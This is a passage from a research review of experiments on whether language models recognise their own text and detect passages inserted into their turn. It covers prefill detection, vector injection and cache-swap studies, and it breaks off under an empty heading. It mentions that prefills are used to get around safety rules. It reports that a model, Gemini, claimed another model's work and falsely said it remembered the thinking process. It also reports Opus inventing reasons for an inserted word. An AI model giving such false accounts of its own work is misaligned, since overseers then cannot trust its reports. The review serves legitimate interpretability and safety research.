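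The information may therefore be present in the model but missing from its answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reached that conclusion about altered activations. It tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and none answered better than chance when asked whether anything had changed. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower when there had been a change. If the same is true of surprise, asking "Was that word unexpected?" could miss information that a confidence rating would reveal.

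### Asking about sampling temperature

Researchers have also asked models about sampling temperature, a setting that affects how surprising their word choices tend to be. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then told it that it had a temperature and asked whether the setting was high or low. In their published examples, it correctly inferred a low setting from its consistent style, but at a high setting its prose was erratic and it again denied having a temperature.

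In their temperature tests with Harvey Lederman, Song and colleagues also varied the topic of the sentence. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants. The topic evidently influenced the answer, although it provides no information about the temperature setting.

No model beat chance at judging its own temperature or another model's, so the test can't measure how large any advantage was. A single short sentence may also contain too few words to reveal the temperature. Longer samples on a neutral subject would give a model that tracks its own surprisal more evidence, and would make it easier to tell whether it does better than another model reading the same text.

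## Whole passages attributed to the model, and the cues by which it disowns them

One short sentence gives little evidence of who or what wrote it, but a paragraph contains many choices of wording. Researchers have therefore tested whether models recognise whole passages as their own, and whether they disown passages that somebody else placed in their turn. Several models do better than chance at this. Most of the evidence suggests that they rely on style, formatting and contradictions, which any other reader could also use.

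### Early tests of self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models two summaries of a news article and asked which one they had written. OpenAI's GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When it saw only one summary, it nearly always denied being the author, even when it was. Panickssery and colleagues used "self" only to mean that the same model had written and judged the text, and did not claim that the model had any notion of itself.

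A second team, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), reached a negative result in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They had ten models write questions whose answers should reveal which model had answered. The models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and later tried to pick out their own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both usually chose Opus's. Davidson and colleagues concluded that models pick the answer they consider best, because the pattern hardly changed when they asked the models which answer they preferred. A strong model can therefore score well on such a test without recognising its own answers.

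A model shown its own text in a new conversation has no stored states from the time of writing, unlike a person who may remember writing an old letter. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, calls recognising such text "amnesic authorship attribution". Low surprisal is an obvious candidate for how the model does this, because the words in text it wrote should mostly be ones it would expect.

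### Whether low surprisal explains the verdicts

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found evidence that familiarity could explain why models favour their own work. They asked models which of two answers was better and compared the choices with each answer's perplexity, a measure that rises with average surprisal. Four of the six open models they analysed favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was about equally strong whether or not one of the answers was their own. However, the researchers did not ask the models who had written the answers.

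*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested whether the model could recognize its own writing. Given one text at a time, the assistant model told its own writing from human writing in three of four datasets, with accuracies between 57% and 66%. The base model performed at chance. Surprisal would have been a good guide, since in one dataset the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs. But the correlation between perplexity and the model's choices never exceeded 0.16, and in most comparisons the model did worse than it would have by choosing the less surprising text.

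The model did use length as a cue. Its answers were usually longer than the alternatives, and once the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, it could barely distinguish its own from those of other assistants. Ackerman and Panickssery also found a vector in the activations that affected its claims of authorship. Cheerful, conversational texts activated the vector most, while unpleasant or technical ones pointed the other way. Adding the vector made the model claim texts regardless of who wrote them, and removing it cut such claims from about 50% to under 30%. These results suggest that post-training had taught the model to recognize assistants' writing in general rather than its own in particular.

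Later results also count against the idea that a model follows a simple rule of treating unsurprising text as its own. Llama's denial that it wrote the Declaration of Independence is one example. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a small Mistral model tended to find human summaries less surprising than its own. Low perplexity does not fully explain quality ratings either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own outputs when it compared only texts with the lowest perplexity. These studies all average surprise over a whole text, though, so they could miss a model that reacts to a few very surprising words.

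### Why later studies disagree

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written each text. They were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In one case GPT-5's answer leaned towards denying authorship on the grounds that a claim without certainty would be unwise, so a denial can reflect caution about claiming credit. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found something similar with computer code, where raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67% depending on how readily a model claimed authorship. With controls, accuracy was between 49% and 58%.

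St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to how the tests were designed. The 21 models they tested were better at recognizing their own text when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and when the texts appeared in the user's message rather than the assistant's turn. Perceived quality again explained much of the result, but most models still beat chance against authors of equal overall ability. The exception was a single text in the assistant's own turn, the condition most like an inserted passage, where every model's estimated accuracy against an equal author was within 5 percentage points of chance.

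The newest models can sometimes identify an author from the text alone. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tried to name the reviewers of papers for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and for none of those by people it rated as unfamiliar. Fable had not written the reviews, so it had no earlier expectations of its own to use. A model that can identify other people's writing this way may identify its own in the same way.

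### Everyday preferences and inserted arguments

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, placed text in the model's own turn, let the model continue and then asked whether all of it was the model's work. Most of the other studies presented the text as something to examine. The team used 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether to drink from a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler. They chose trivial topics because a model that rejects an inserted plan to seize power may only be objecting to the plan. They put each question to each model in seven wordings and kept only those on which its choice never changed, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

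The inserted text argued for or against the model's usual choice. It was unfinished reasoning before the answer, roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or a complete earlier answer followed by the user's request for a final choice. In the main experiment, the tested model had written this text itself in a separate session, on instructions to argue for a given option, so "not me" was correct only in the sense that the model had not produced the words in that conversation.

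Wang and colleagues measured two outcomes, resistance and detection. They counted a model as resisting if its final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. They counted it as detecting the insertion if it answered "not me" to a later question about authorship, which it had to answer without reasoning first.

When the inserted reasoning opposed its choice, Opus had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and resisted 48.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model flags an insertion and how often it accepts an untouched answer. Opus had no false positives, so its score is the average of 100% and 35.2%, and it missed almost two thirds of the insertions. It flagged only 9% of the complete earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the inserted reasoning, while four of the eight models flagged almost nothing anywhere.

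Across all models, types of insertion and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. Opus's results with opposing reasoning show how the two came apart. The paper gives the figures of 11% and 25%, and the other two follow from the totals:

| | Returned to its usual choice | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "not me" | about 24% | 11% |
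| Answered "me" | 25% | about 40% |

In a quarter of cases, Opus returned to its usual choice and then attributed the whole text to itself. Treating the return as a sign that Opus had recognised the insertion would have been wrong about half the time.

However, the outcomes in this table are not fully independent. Opus returned to its usual choice in about 69% of the cases it flagged and 38% of those it did not. The correlation of 0.08 compares averages for whole conditions, so it can hide such a relationship. The relationship may arise because Opus finished its answer before it judged the authorship, so any return to its usual choice was already in the transcript as a clue. In one explanation, Opus pointed out that the reasoning favoured saltwater but the answer was freshwater, and took the contradiction as evidence of tampering.

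### Style drives the verdict, preference drives the answer

To separate the effect of style from that of opinion, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its argument. They reported the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. With an odds ratio of 4.73, for example, a detection rate of 20% would rise to 54%.

| Model | Detection: reworded by another model | Detection: opposes usual choice | Resistance: reworded by another model | Resistance: opposes usual choice |
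|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

Unfamiliar wording had a far larger effect on whether the three Claude models disowned the text than disagreement with their usual choices did. It had little consistent effect on whether they followed the text, and Opus's figure of 1.60 fell to about 1.07 in an analysis that allowed for differences between questions. Disagreement with its usual choice affected Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, but rewording did not, so the finding about style does not extend to all models.

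The very large effect of preference on resistance is partly built into the measure. If the inserted text supports the model's usual choice, the model can "resist" only by abandoning that choice. A model that ignored the insertion and answered as it always does would therefore show a very large effect without judging who wrote the text. Opus also resisted more often on questions where its choice had been more consistent beforehand, but its detection rate stayed about the same, which supports this reading.

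The gap was widest on serious questions. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 331 items about ethics and matters such as seeking power. With inserted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to guessing. When Opus rejected the inserted position, it almost never disowned the text, and instead blamed the question or treated the text as its own mistake. In one case, the inserted answer was that waking a niece for school is immoral. Opus reversed the verdict and remarked that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

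Tests with exaggerated styles confirmed that some models disown passages only when the difference in style is larger. Opus disowned 93% of passages rewritten in pirate dialect. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, disowned 1% of passages in capital letters but 96% of those in a kind of internet baby talk. DeepSeek V3 disowned almost none of the pirate or capitalised passages and only 7.5% of the baby talk.

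### Tags, successes and kinds of transcript

Wang and colleagues also let Opus explain its verdicts, and had another model classify the reasons in 2,322 cases where Opus said "not me". For inserted reasoning, Opus cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, mainly a visible tag marking the start of the reasoning. For inserted openings, it cited the voice in 77% of explanations, and claims to tastes or experiences it does not have in 57%. For inserted earlier answers, it cited a contradiction with what came later in half of its explanations.

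These explanations may not identify the real cause. The paper's examples of untouched answers with reasoning contain the same kind of tag, and Opus flagged no untouched answers in the main test. If the other untouched answers had the tag too, the tag alone cannot have produced the verdict, however often Opus mentioned it.

In longer transcripts, the researchers tested how a cue affected the verdicts by removing it. Their testing software had accidentally left tags containing encoded data in messages written by GPT-5.2. The software did not display the tags, but the models received them, and Opus sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags shifted Opus's verdicts by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on programming tasks.

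Success was another cue, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim programming work that had succeeded than work that had failed. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed it and falsely added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful repairs.

The ranking of the models also reversed between kinds of transcript. The table gives balanced accuracy for two wordings of the question about authorship:

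| Model and question | Programming tasks | Everyday chats | Simulated agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, basic question | 80.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2, basic question | 41.0% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, told to reason first | 52.2% | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.2, told to reason first | 55.0% | 65.8% | 64.0% |

A general ability to recognise one's own past output should not disappear when the subject changes from software to gardening. Asking Opus to think before answering also removed nearly all of its success on programming tasks, which would be odd if it had such an ability. More likely, each kind of transcript contains different clues, and the wording of the question affects which ones a model uses.

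Opus answered "not me" for 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent had behaved badly. This is its most striking result, but it has no control, because the researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus itself behaving badly. As with the pizza sentence, a model that answered "not me" every time would have looked just as perceptive.

### Conversations that none of the models had written

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes close to isolating what a model can detect from the text alone. They took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant message in each with text from another source, and asked 14 models how likely it was that the message came from a different source than the rest. The datasets are older than the tested models, so the models had written no part of the original conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5, by comparing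 the message with those around it. Three older GPT models scored below 0.5.

Models rarely used this ability unprompted. When the researchers only asked them to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by four of the same researchers, Africa, Souly and colleagues had already called the ability shallow and inconsistent.

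Reading the text is therefore enough to catch many inserted passages, and the cues that changed the verdicts were all in the text. But this does not prove that models use only the text when they judge their own turn, because Wang and colleagues studied behaviour, not the mechanisms inside the models. Their finding about style is also compatible with an internal signal of surprise. Rewording a passage changes words throughout it, whereas reversing its opinion may change only a few, so rewording could well raise the average surprisal more. They did not measure surprisal, so their results do not show whether Opus was reacting to an unfamiliar style, as any reader might, or to the failure of its own predictions.

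Based on his experiments with single inserted words, Lindsey suggests that models might recognise their own writing by checking it against their earlier intentions. To test this for whole passages, researchers could give Opus's transcripts to a different model, along with samples of Opus's normal writing, and ask which parts Opus had not written. If the other model did as well as Opus, Opus's answers would give no reason to think it had used anything beyond the text.

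## An odd word put into the model's answer, and whether the model checks it against its earlier plan

Researchers can test whether a model judges an odd word in its answer by what it had computed beforehand. They do this by altering the model's stored states while leaving the text unchanged. Lindsey ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models in October 2025, and Asvin G. and Lindsey ran it on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in May 2026. In both experiments the model often changed its judgment of the answer, so that judgment depends on the stored states. It is much less clear whether those states contain a plan for the answer or only the model's understanding of the question.

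### The forced reply "bread"

Lindsey gave Claude an everyday sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it thought about when it read the line. He told it to answer immediately, but filled in the reply himself with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually called the word an accident.

That answer is correct, but it is weak evidence about how Claude reached it. Anyone who reads the exchange can see that "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a painting, and the question suggests an accident. The experiment also inserted words in every condition, so its results, like those for the pizza sentence, give no false positive rate.

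Lindsey's next experiment is more informative. He made a vector for "bread" by recording Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. He then added the vector to the activations at the sentence's tokens, leaving the sentence and the inserted reply unchanged. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model he tested, more often claimed that it had meant to say the word.

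Lindsey describes the vector as injected "retroactively", which puzzled a reader in a forum discussion of his paper. The reader asked how tampering with an earlier turn could matter, since a model processes the whole conversation before it replies. Another reader answered that the injection interferes with the "re-reading". Opus never chose "bread" at an earlier moment. The network processes the sentence, the inserted word and the question in order, and the vector changes the information stored at the sentence, which later positions use.

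In the published "bread" example, Opus accepted the word as intentional, made up a reason why it had come to mind, and then backed down because the reason was bizarre. In a second example, it gave a more plausible reason and kept to it. Both reasons were false, since Lindsey had inserted the word and any inclination Opus had towards it came from his vector. Opus's judgement of whether it intended a word can evidently depend on its stored states even when it invents the explanation for that judgement.

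### What the controls exclude

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random sentence-word pairs, at five injection strengths and at evenly spaced layers throughout the network. Claude Sonnet 4 classified each response, based on about its first 20 tokens, by whether it claimed the word was intended. Lindsey calls the share of responses that disowned the word the apology rate. A response that accepted the word and then disowned it counted as an acceptance.

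He also injected vectors for random other words, because any strong disturbance to the network might change its answer. If disturbance alone explained the effect, a vector for "volcanoes" would make Opus accept "bread" as readily as a vector for "bread" does. The effect depended on whether the vector matched the word, and within a certain range of layers the matching vector significantly reduced apologies.

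The "bread" vector might also push Opus to talk about bread, or to agree with questions about it, wherever the vector is present. To test this, Lindsey moved it from the sentence to the later question about whether the word was an accident. It had no similar effect there, even though it was closer to Opus's answer. The pattern has to be in place before the inserted word, so the vector has a more specific effect than making Opus agreeable.

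The vector might also have overwritten the sentence, so that Opus in effect read a line about bread. In that case, it would be unsurprising that Opus accepted "bread". To check this, he asked Opus to repeat the sentence word for word under the same injection. In a companion experiment with the same injection, Opus could both name the injected word and copy the sentence correctly when the injection was at intermediate strengths and within a range of layers.

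The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other Claude models showed it less strongly. Lindsey scored each model by its largest fall in apologies at any layer and strength, measured against whichever comparison condition had the lower apology rate. Picking the largest fall exaggerates small effects. Suppose a model's true apology rate is 90% whatever the injection, and an experimenter runs 50 trials at each of 50 combinations of layer and strength. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 80%, so the model will seem to show a ten-point fall. The result for Opus 4.1 is more secure because it appeared across neighbouring layers, but a small fall in another model may be due to chance.

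The ranking also can't show why the Opus models ranked highest. Lindsey notes that the Claude models differ in many ways at once, including their post-training. Anthropic trains its models to resist prefills, because people use them to get around safety rules, and he suggests that checking whether an answer fits earlier states could help the models resist.

### A layer that does not fit an intention to speak

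The effect in Opus 4.1 peaked slightly past the middle of the network. In the companion experiment, Lindsey used the same request and the same injection on the sentence, but let Opus choose its own word. The injected word or a related one tended to become Opus's answer when he injected it at the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through. But injecting the word at that layer did not make Opus accept a forced reply.

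He concludes that Opus uses different mechanisms to report what it is thinking about and to check whether it intended a word. The two results also suggest, though he does not say so, that Opus disowned words it would have been fairly likely to produce. This is an inference, because he measured the two effects in separate runs. But it counts against the simple explanation that the model looks up the word it had chosen and compares it with the word that appeared. If acceptance depended on what Opus had been about to say, the injection that does most to make it say "bread" should also do most to make it accept "bread", and it did not.

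The architecture suggests an explanation. If the check takes place around the middle of the network, it can't use what earlier positions compute in higher layers. A vector added two-thirds of the way through would come too late to affect the check, but could still affect which word the model would output. The check would then use intermediate results that the network later turns into a prediction, not the prediction itself. Lindsey allows for this when he describes recomputing from the raw text and consulting an earlier intention as two ends of a spectrum.

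### Concordance heads

Lindsey suggests that components called concordance heads could do the checking. An attention head is a part of a layer that selects which earlier positions to read by matching a query computed at the current position against keys stored at the earlier ones. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues identified heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention depends on whether two things belong together.

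Kamath and colleagues tested a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. At the word "yellow", the concordance heads attended to "banana" and passed on a signal that the property was plausible. When the question had "red" instead, the discordance heads attended to "banana" and passed on a signal that the statement was wrong. The researchers then made the input to these heads look more like "red" and less like "yellow", without changing the text, and Haiku's answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head was enough to flip an answer.

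In the "bread" experiment, the query would represent the inserted word and the key the output Opus had intended. A match would lead Opus to accept the word. Lindsey calls these heads a natural candidate, but he did not trace them in the experiment.

The banana result also gives a reason to doubt that a planned word is involved. Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. The heads compared "yellow" directly with what Haiku had stored at "banana". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that Haiku had first computed the sum. It seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart.

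A concordance head could likewise compare "bread" with whatever the network has stored at the sentence. Adding a "bread" vector to those states would create a match, and Opus would accept the word. The proposed mechanism therefore explains the effect even if Opus never planned to say anything in particular.

Kamath and colleagues also found that turning a "No" into a "Yes" took a stronger intervention than the reverse. They suggest that several heads check different aspects of a statement, and that all of them must find a match before the model accepts it. If the same is true of "bread", Lindsey was attempting the harder change, from rejection to acceptance. That might be why the injection made the model accept the word more often, but not always.

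### Swapping the stored question in Llama

Asvin G. and Lindsey altered stored states without adding an artificial vector. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, one open and one specific in each pair. One open prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and its partner began "Describe haggis". Other pairs matched sports with hockey, chemical elements with mercury, and philosophers with Socrates. Both prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so the stored states of one could replace those of the other position by position.

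The researchers first looked for signs that Llama commits to a topic. They sampled 50 answers to each open prompt. In all eight domains, the assistant model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model did and covered fewer topics. They also started some answers with words of their own, such as "Haggis is". The assistant model's later predictions were less certain when those words followed "Think of a food" than when they followed "Describe haggis". The base model showed the opposite pattern.

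Both results are consistent with an early commitment, but neither shows when Llama chooses. A model that writes about pizza nine times out of ten may choose pizza before it starts writing or only when it reaches the name of the dish, and the sampled answers would look the same either way. The experiment with stored states was meant to distinguish these two cases.

For that experiment, the system prompt told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. Llama had to answer the question, examine its answer for signs of this, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the keys and values stored at the user's question with those from the specific prompt. They ran the same swap on two kinds of answer:

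| Question in the text | Answer in the text | States swapped in | Verdict without the swap | Verdict with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | A food Llama chose freely | Describe haggis | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Think of a food | An inserted opening about haggis | Describe haggis | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The swap pushed the verdict in opposite directions depending on the answer, so swapping states doesn't simply make Llama more likely to flag any answer or less able to detect anything. The verdict depended on whether the answer agreed with the states at the question.

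Asvin G. and Lindsey induced false alarms in all eight domains, but they counted a domain as a success if the swap worked at any of the points they tried. Swapping at the first generated token worked in five of the eight. Trying several points gives more chances of success, and the paper doesn't report how often swaps between unrelated questions cause false alarms. A swap from "Think of a food" to another open question about food would be a useful comparison, since it would disturb the model's states without creating an obvious conflict with the answer.

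The test of true detections used the five domains in which a short insertion of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered a verdict of "prefilled": food, sport, chemical element, art form and technology. Before the swap, Llama gave that verdict a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99. After it, the probability fell to 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the other four. The drop is large, but Llama was not a dependable detector even before the swap, since three of the eight domains did not qualify and 0.56 is barely above the 50% chance stated in the system prompt.

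### A verdict formed after the answer

The swap still reversed Llama's verdict when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. This late swap changed the states stored for the question but left those stored for the answer intact. If Llama had detected "haggis" as foreign when the word appeared and only reported this later, the record would have been in the answer's states, and the swap would not have removed it. Llama must therefore have made the decisive comparison when it evaluated the answer.

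They also tested whether the swap affected the verdict through the activation patterns that track surprisal and entropy. At each layer, they calculated how the swap changed what attention brought forward from the question, then split this change into a part within those patterns and a part outside them. Adding only the part within the patterns did not change the verdict, while adding only the part outside them reproduced the full effect of the swap.

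The test covers only the patterns already found, so Llama could represent surprise in some other form. It is also no surprise that the states stored at the question carry no record of surprise at the answer, because the network computed them before the answer existed. Still, together with the late swap, the result shows that Llama's judgment about who wrote an answer can change while its original reaction to the words stays the same. Becoming less certain after an unexpected word seems to be a separate process from later disowning it.

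The "bread" experiment can't show whether the same holds for Claude. The vector was already in place when the network processed "bread", so it may have made the word less surprising. Opus could then have based its judgment on a stored signal of surprise. To rule this out, Lindsey would have to let the network process "bread" normally and only then alter the states at the sentence, as in the late swap.

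### The objection from rereading

A transformer uses stored keys and values even when it only rereads a question, so a verdict that depends on stored states doesn't by itself show that the model compared the answer with an earlier expectation. Showing this also requires evidence that those states contain the expectation and that the verdict depends on that part of them.

Critics of the "bread" experiment have raised versions of this problem. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody knows exactly what the injected vector represents in the network. Lindsey recorded it when Claude was about to talk about bread, so he hoped it would represent an intention to say the word. The essay suggests that it might instead represent that bread would fit naturally into what follows. A commenter discussing Lindsey's paper similarly suggested that the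 vector made the model less sure that the original sentence had nothing to do with bread. On either account, Opus finds the reply reasonable because the earlier sentence now seems to suggest bread.

Lindsey's controls do not rule this out. A "volcanoes" vector would not make the sentence suggest bread, and a "bread" vector on the later question would leave the sentence as it was. Both controls should therefore fail to produce the effect whether Opus consults a plan or rereads the sentence. The copying check shows only that Opus could still repeat the words. A vector added around the middle of the network does not change the lower layers, and Lindsey suggests that heads in early layers may do the copying. Opus could repeat every word about the crooked painting while the states in later layers associated the sentence with bread.

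The objection is stronger against the haggis experiment. The argument in the rest of this sub-section is not taken from the literature. The swap replaced everything stored at the user's question, so Llama read "Describe haggis" there. The visible text stayed the same, but the network could no longer read the original question, except through traces in the states of the answer. A person who saw "Describe haggis" above an essay on pizza would say that something was wrong, but would find nothing odd in an answer beginning "Haggis is". Rereading alone therefore predicts the false alarms in eight of eight domains and the missed detections in five of five.

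Llama's behaviour without a swap is harder to explain this way. Haggis is a legitimate answer to "Think of a food", yet Llama called it prefilled. Llama may have planned to write about a different food, but the opening was also in the wrong form. Asvin G. and Lindsey had taken it from Llama's answer to the specific prompt, where the user had already named the dish. When Llama answered a similar open question about physics without any insertion, it first announced its choice with "The concept I've chosen to explain is". An answer that starts "Haggis is" skips that step, and any attentive reader could notice the omission.

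Llama's explanations don't show which of these possibilities is right. The system prompt told it to look for unnatural phrasing, a change of style or a voice that was not its own, and the transcripts printed in the paper discuss style and come from runs without a swap. The analyses Llama wrote after a swap would be more useful. If it wrote that it should have described haggis, the swap had changed the question. If it wrote that it had meant to choose a different food, that would be some evidence of a plan, though Llama could also have made it up.

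The simplest control would be to ask Llama to repeat the question after the swap. If it answered "Describe haggis", the swap would have changed Llama's representation of the question. Researchers could then swap only the states in the higher layers and look for a setting where Llama still repeated "Think of a food" but reversed its verdict. That would show that the verdict depended on more than the question's wording. It would not quite show that the verdict depended on a plan, because the higher layers also hold the question's meaning.

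A second control would leave the stored states alone and vary the inserted topic. Researchers could start one answer with "The food I've chosen is haggis" and another with the same words followed by the food Llama names most often, so that both have the right form. If Llama checks its plan, it should disown haggis more often. To rule out a reaction to unusual foods, the two dishes should be ones that people name about equally often but Llama does not. Asvin G. and Lindsey's 50 sampled answers to each open prompt already provide a rough measure of Llama's preferences. If detection depends on a plan, Llama should detect inserted topics more often the rarer they are among those answers.

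For "bread", the best control would separate the sentence from the prediction that followed it. The network predicts its reply at the last position before the reply starts, but Lindsey added his vector earlier, at the tokens of the sentence, so the altered sentence influenced everything computed after it, including that prediction. An experimenter could keep the sentence altered until the prediction has been made, then restore the sentence's original states just before asking whether the word was an accident. If Opus still accepted "bread", its answer would have to depend on something stored after the sentence, such as the prediction or the processing of the inserted word. If it went back to calling the word an accident, it had been rereading the sentence. The reverse test would leave the sentence altered and restore the states after it.

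### Whether the intervention changes only the report

The blogger kindgracekind finds the "bread" result intriguing but unsatisfying for a different reason, writing that "all bets are off" once someone has modified a model's internals. The injected states might affect what the model reports afterwards without being what it normally uses to detect an inserted word.

The claim that any modification could produce any result is too strong if taken literally. Random vectors did not work as well as the matching ones, and the haggis swap pushed the verdict in opposite directions for different answers, so the content of the altered states mattered.

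It is harder to answer the narrower complaint that an injection can show a state can change the model's verdict, but the model may not rely on that state when nobody interferes. A strong artificial vector might activate a mechanism that has little effect in ordinary conversations. Opus might normally disown "bread" because the text looks odd, and accept it under injection because the vector has affected the report in an unusual way. Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter injections in training, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions.

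The haggis swap is less vulnerable to this complaint, because Llama computes the swapped states itself whenever a user asks it to describe haggis. The combination of one question's states with an answer written for another is still unnatural. A further test could remove information instead of adding it. Researchers could block later positions from reading the prediction the network made just before "bread", while leaving the sentence and the reply readable. If the apology rate fell, that would show that the ordinary verdict depends on the prediction. If the rate stayed the same, Opus could evidently recognise the odd word without that prediction.

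### Reusing an expectation without representing a self

A model could check a word against its earlier expectation without representing that expectation as its own. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* largely accepts that something like a comparison with earlier processing takes place, but disputes that this amounts to introspection. People online often disown odd text with remarks like "My cat stepped on the keyboard" or "whoops, replied to the wrong comment". A network trained on such text predicts it better by tracking when a message takes an unexpected turn and then assigning a higher probability to an excuse.

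According to the essay, the network would also have a reason to use stored states for this, which the essay calls "efficient reutilization". The network has already computed what is likely to come next, and fetching that result takes less work than computing it again. The same process could apply to anyone's text. A model reading a Reddit thread could use it to judge that a commenter didn't mean to type a string of random letters, and an injected vector might make the model accept the letters as intended.

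If this explanation is right, base models should show a version of the "bread" effect, even for text by fictional or anonymous writers. An experimenter could give a base model a forum exchange in which one user replies "bread" and another asks whether that was an accident. If injecting "bread" at an earlier message made the model more likely to have the first user say the word was intended, the effect would not depend on the model identifying with the speaker. If the effect occurred only in the assistant's turn of a post-trained model, that would be more reason to think the model treats the assistant's words differently from other people's. Lindsey's experiments do not show how far models tie such states to the assistant in particular, and he lists this as an open question.

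### Evidence from other models

Attempts to reproduce Lindsey's paper have focused mainly on his separate test of whether a model reports an injected pattern when no word is odd. Lederman and Mahowald reproduced that result in large open models, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Latent Introspection* is closer to the "bread" experiment because it altered the model's internal states from an earlier turn of the conversation. It found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was sensitive to the change in ways that sampling its answers can miss. However, it asked the model about the injection, not about a word in the model's own reply.

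The "bread" result comes from Claude models up to Opus 4.1, which Lindsey tested before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The haggis result comes from Llama-3.1-70B, and Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the most capable ones of the time. Outsiders can't inject vectors into Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, but they could run the "bread" experiment on a large open model and also restore the sentence's states before asking about the word.

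## A pattern injected into the network while the text stays ordinary

In the "bread" experiment, the odd word was visible in the conversation, so Claude could have judged it by rereading. Lindsey's best-known experiment contains no odd word. He added a pattern to the network's activations and asked the model whether it detected anything. The text is the same with and without the pattern, so anyone who has only the text can only guess whether the pattern was added. Surprise may still play a part, because the altered network could assign ordinary text a low probability and infer from this that something is wrong.

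### How the pattern gets in

Lindsey made most of his concept vectors in the same way as the one for "bread", from Claude's activations just before it talked about a given word. For a few examples he compared two prompts that differed in one respect. Subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters left a vector for "all caps". He then added the vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

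h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one position, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection.

Claude read in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. The next question was whether Claude detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while Claude wrote its answer.

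The vector stays in place during the answer, so a model steered towards dust tends to write about dust whether or not it has detected anything. Lindsey therefore counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent and the model claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, then named the right concept. Under the "ocean" vector, the model once denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", which counted as a failure. In another answer, the model began with a denial, wrote "my typical amphitheaters", broke off and reported "amphitheaters" as the injected thought. It was reacting to an unexpected word of its own, and the answer failed because the model could have identified the word by reading what it had just written.

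### What Claude detected

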